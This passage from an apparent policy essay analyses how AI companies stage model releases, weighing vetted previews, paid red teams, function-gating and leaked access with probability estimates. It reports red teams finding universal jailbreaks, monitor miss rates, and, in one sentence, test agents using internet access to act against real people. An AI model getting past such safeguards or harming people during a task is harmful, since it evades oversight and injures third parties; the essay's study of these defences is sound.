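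However, a company that keeps attackers out doesn't learn what they can do. The vetted group would almost certainly contain none of the 50 people capable of finding a jailbreak. If the company initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the model was breakable, its estimate would still be almost exactly 50 percent after a week, or even a year, without incident. The rule of three would put an upper limit of 0.03 percent on the rate of misuse among vetted users, but that limit doesn't apply to the public, because the company chose these users for being unlike the public.

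A vetted preview can answer other questions, such as whether honest users can still do their normal work. OpenAI wanted to find this out because the new safeguards sometimes paused or blocked legitimate requests. Security professionals are good people to ask because much of their work looks like an attack.

Some vetted users can use a model without all the safeguards that the public version will have. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards during the GPT-5.6 preview. Mynavi News' *Google、「Gemini 4 Argon」を一般公開* (2026) reports that Fairwind members can use Argon without its cybersecurity safeguards. Work with these versions may show what the model can do, and therefore what the safeguards need to block, but it can't show whether the safeguards succeed in blocking it.

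### Paying people to break the model

A company can get that evidence from adversarial testers, often called red teams, who try to break a model and report how they did it. Suppose it hires ten testers as able as the 50 people in the example, each with a 20 percent chance of finding a jailbreak in a week if one exists. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. After a week without a jailbreak, the company could lower its estimate that the model is breakable from 50 percent to about 10 percent. It would need a cohort of two million to get ten such people by lottery.

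Real testers have usually succeeded in jailbreaking models. Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that his team had broken every system it tested, although the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models released six months apart. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times report, also describes major safety gaps in every leading model the institute had tested.

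The best result for defenders came in January 2026. CNAS reports that testers spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones. The rule of three applies to hours as well as to users, so if discoveries came at a constant rate, finding none in 1,700 hours would be consistent with a rate as high as about one every 570 hours. People who copy jailbreaks need only one that works, and at that upper rate a thousand attackers spending ten hours each would find about 18 universal jailbreaks between them.

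The rate also changes over time because attackers improve. In February the UK institute developed a new attack that CNAS credits with making jailbreaks easier to find. In April the institute found its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours. GPT-5.5 is another company's model with different safeguards, so this doesn't mean that the new attack had undone Anthropic's result from January. But new attacks like this one mean that a clean test result is reliable only for a limited time.

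Anthropic's statement on 30 June that it knew of no universal jailbreak can be true even though the institute had jailbroken Fable 5 and extended that jailbreak to long tasks within days. Anthropic uses "universal" for a jailbreak that unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviour, and CNAS doesn't describe the institute's jailbreak as universal. A jailbreak can work throughout a long task but only for one type of task. The institute may also have tested the model before Anthropic finished its safeguards. Anthropic's statement covered only what it knew that day, and less than four weeks later Pliny announced the universal jailbreak he was withholding.

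OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model's general release, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and they didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

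OpenAI had itself searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. The best one it found succeeded on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after OpenAI had improved the safeguards. Four private firms also tested the model for over a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found. The institute's successes show that fixing all the known jailbreaks is weak evidence that no others exist.

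Results also depend on who does the testing. FAR.AI, using only public techniques, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 in July. The institute's experts had much more help, including access to the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. An ordinary attacker would have neither, and could need weeks to do what the institute did in six hours. But attackers far outnumber testers and have no deadline.

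Testers nearly always succeed eventually, so the effort they need is more informative than whether they succeed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. But a company that worries about users copying jailbreaks also needs to know how far one would spread. Testers' work can't show this, because they report jailbreaks to the company instead of posting them on Discord.

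Testing dangerous abilities also has risks. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had used their internet access to act against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls, and could resume most of the tests by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

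### Five ways to choose the first users

The table compares five kinds of cohort for the company with ten million users, 1,000 of whom are attackers. The first three cohorts each contain about 1 percent of users.

| First users | Attackers among them | What a quiet period shows | Harm it caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random individuals | About 10 | Misuse is rare for now and easy jailbreaks are unlikely | About 99% of harm that grows with the number of users, but much less of the harm that needs one success |
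| People who opt in | About 500, if half of all attackers sign up | The model is probably hard to break, unless successful attackers are hiding it | Harm to ordinary users, but only about half of what attackers could do |
| Whole communities or regions | About 10 on average, but possibly none or dozens | Less per user than a random draw, because members resemble one another | Spread to other communities, but not copying within the chosen ones |
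| Vetted organisations | Few or none | Honest users aren't misusing the model | Most misuse, as long as nobody else gets in |
| Paid adversarial testers | Everyone attacks, but to report the results | Jailbreaks are hard to find with the testers' skills and time | Nearly all public harm, since the public has no access |

Users who opt in and paid testers can be equally skilled, but testers are paid for reporting a working jailbreak, while volunteers may prefer to keep one secret. A lack of reports from testers is therefore stronger evidence that they found none. Giving whole communities access is a poor way to count rare incidents because of the design effect, but it is still the best of the five options for studying how users copy each other.

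A company can give access to several of these cohorts in turn. OpenAI gave access to private testers on 3 June, partners on 26 June and the public on 9 July. Google released Argon to vetted users first, then gradually to subscribers. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode* reports that its writer, a paying subscriber, still didn't have the model at midday on launch day.

The order in which groups get access matters because each group can make release to the next one safer. Testers can find jailbreaks while nobody else can copy them, and partners can then check whether the fixes have made the model annoying to use. If partners came first and testers only after the general release, the company would learn about the jailbreaks at the same time as attackers.

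### Holding back functions instead of users

A company can also give everyone the model but limit who can use its most dangerous functions. GPT-5.6 has worked this way since July. Anyone can ask it to help find a bug in code, but only members of a vetted programme can have it search for weaknesses on a large scale or chain several of them into an attack. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a single underlying model, with access divided in much the same way.

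Releasing a model to everyone with some functions blocked restricts honest users much less than a vetted release does. A novelist or an accountant loses nothing if the model refuses to build an attack on a server. The company also gets evidence from the whole public, including attackers, about whether the safeguards work. It can then unblock more functions in stages, much as a percentage rollout gradually admits more users.

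The safeguards that a jailbreak bypasses are usually the same ones that keep general users out of the reserved functions. Someone with a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 could therefore use many of those functions without applying for access. During a vetted preview, the same person could not try the jailbreak because they would not have access to the model.

OpenAI argues that severe harm takes several successful steps, and that its safeguards can stop an attack at any of them. On a deliberately difficult set of test cases, its monitoring system caught 80.6 percent of the cyber examples. If an attack needed five dangerous answers and the monitor independently missed each one 19.4 percent of the time, all five would get through about 0.03 percent of the time. But the misses probably wouldn't be independent, and the institute's jailbreaks, some of which kept working through long tasks, suggest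 that the real protection is much weaker. OpenAI can also review an account's behaviour over many conversations and suspend it.

Holding back a function is most reliable when the public system lacks the ability, rather than having it and refusing to use it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has extra training in finding unknown flaws and building attacks from them. Only approved security workers can use it, and jailbreaking the public model wouldn't give anyone the benefit of that training. A company can also switch off fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, and no prompt can switch it back on.

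Anthropic applied a similar idea to safeguards. When it announced Mythos Preview, it planned to test new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. Attackers who got past them there would gain less, and Anthropic could fix the safeguards before relying on them for a more dangerous model. This can work well against jailbreaks that attackers use straight away, but it also lets patient attackers practise on the weaker model before they attack the more dangerous one.

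### Who gets left out

Vetting shuts out many people who would use a model well. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. By June, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview or were due to get it. That is about 0.1 percent of those who need such tools, even if they number only 200,000.

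Small firms and independent researchers may also not know how to get access. Google published no selection criteria when it reserved another security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. OpenAI's programme is more open, because individuals can apply by verifying their identity.

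The exclusion matters more if attackers soon get similar tools elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. A hospital supplier still on a waiting list would then face well-equipped attackers before it had time to prepare.

One argument for a short list is that the first partners' repairs can protect people who never use the model. Anthropic reports that the roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and it chose new partners whose software many other organisations depend on. It also thinks that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws is slower than finding them. If so, giving the model to ten times as many people would produce many more reports but not ten times as many repairs.

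A company that leaves out independent researchers also loses some of the people most likely to find and report a jailbreak. It can make up for this by inviting them as testers, but it will tend to invite those it already knows. An outsider with an unusual approach would have a better chance of getting access in an open preview.

### When the government approves the customers

The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* describes the GPT-5.6 preview as the first time an American lab had limited a leading model to a list of government-approved customers. It also points out that a government with the power to restrict a launch can stop one. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to making it the default because it kept the model from developers, security workers and foreign partners who needed it.

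There is a reasonable case for involving the government, because its intelligence agencies may know that an apparently respectable applicant works for a hostile state, and a company has a commercial interest in admitting paying customers quickly. But officials who approve individual customers can also favour some companies and punish others, and the administration's quarrel with Anthropic suggests that this risk is real. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce it. The risk would also be lower if the government only tested the model, as CAISI did, and the company chose the customers.

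### When access leaks

A vetted release protects the public only while access stays with the people who passed the checks. If each approved user has a 0.1 percent chance of having a password or access key stolen in any month, the chance of at least one theft that month is 63 percent with 1,000 users, and a theft is almost certain with 10,000. Adding more honest defenders to a programme therefore also makes it more likely that an attacker will get in.

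A leak from a vetted programme can also be worse than a leak from a percentage rollout. A key stolen from a vetted user may give access to a version of the model without some of the safeguards that ordinary users get, so the thief doesn't need a jailbreak. Activity that would look suspicious from an ordinary account, such as probing hundreds of programs for weaknesses, may look like the approved user's normal work.

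Companies have taken precautions against this. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security and returns those who don't to ordinary access. Google's programme restricts access to approved teams and forbids partners to share or resell it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. These rules help against careless or greedy partners, but they wouldn't necessarily have stopped the outsiders who reportedly got into Mythos Preview.
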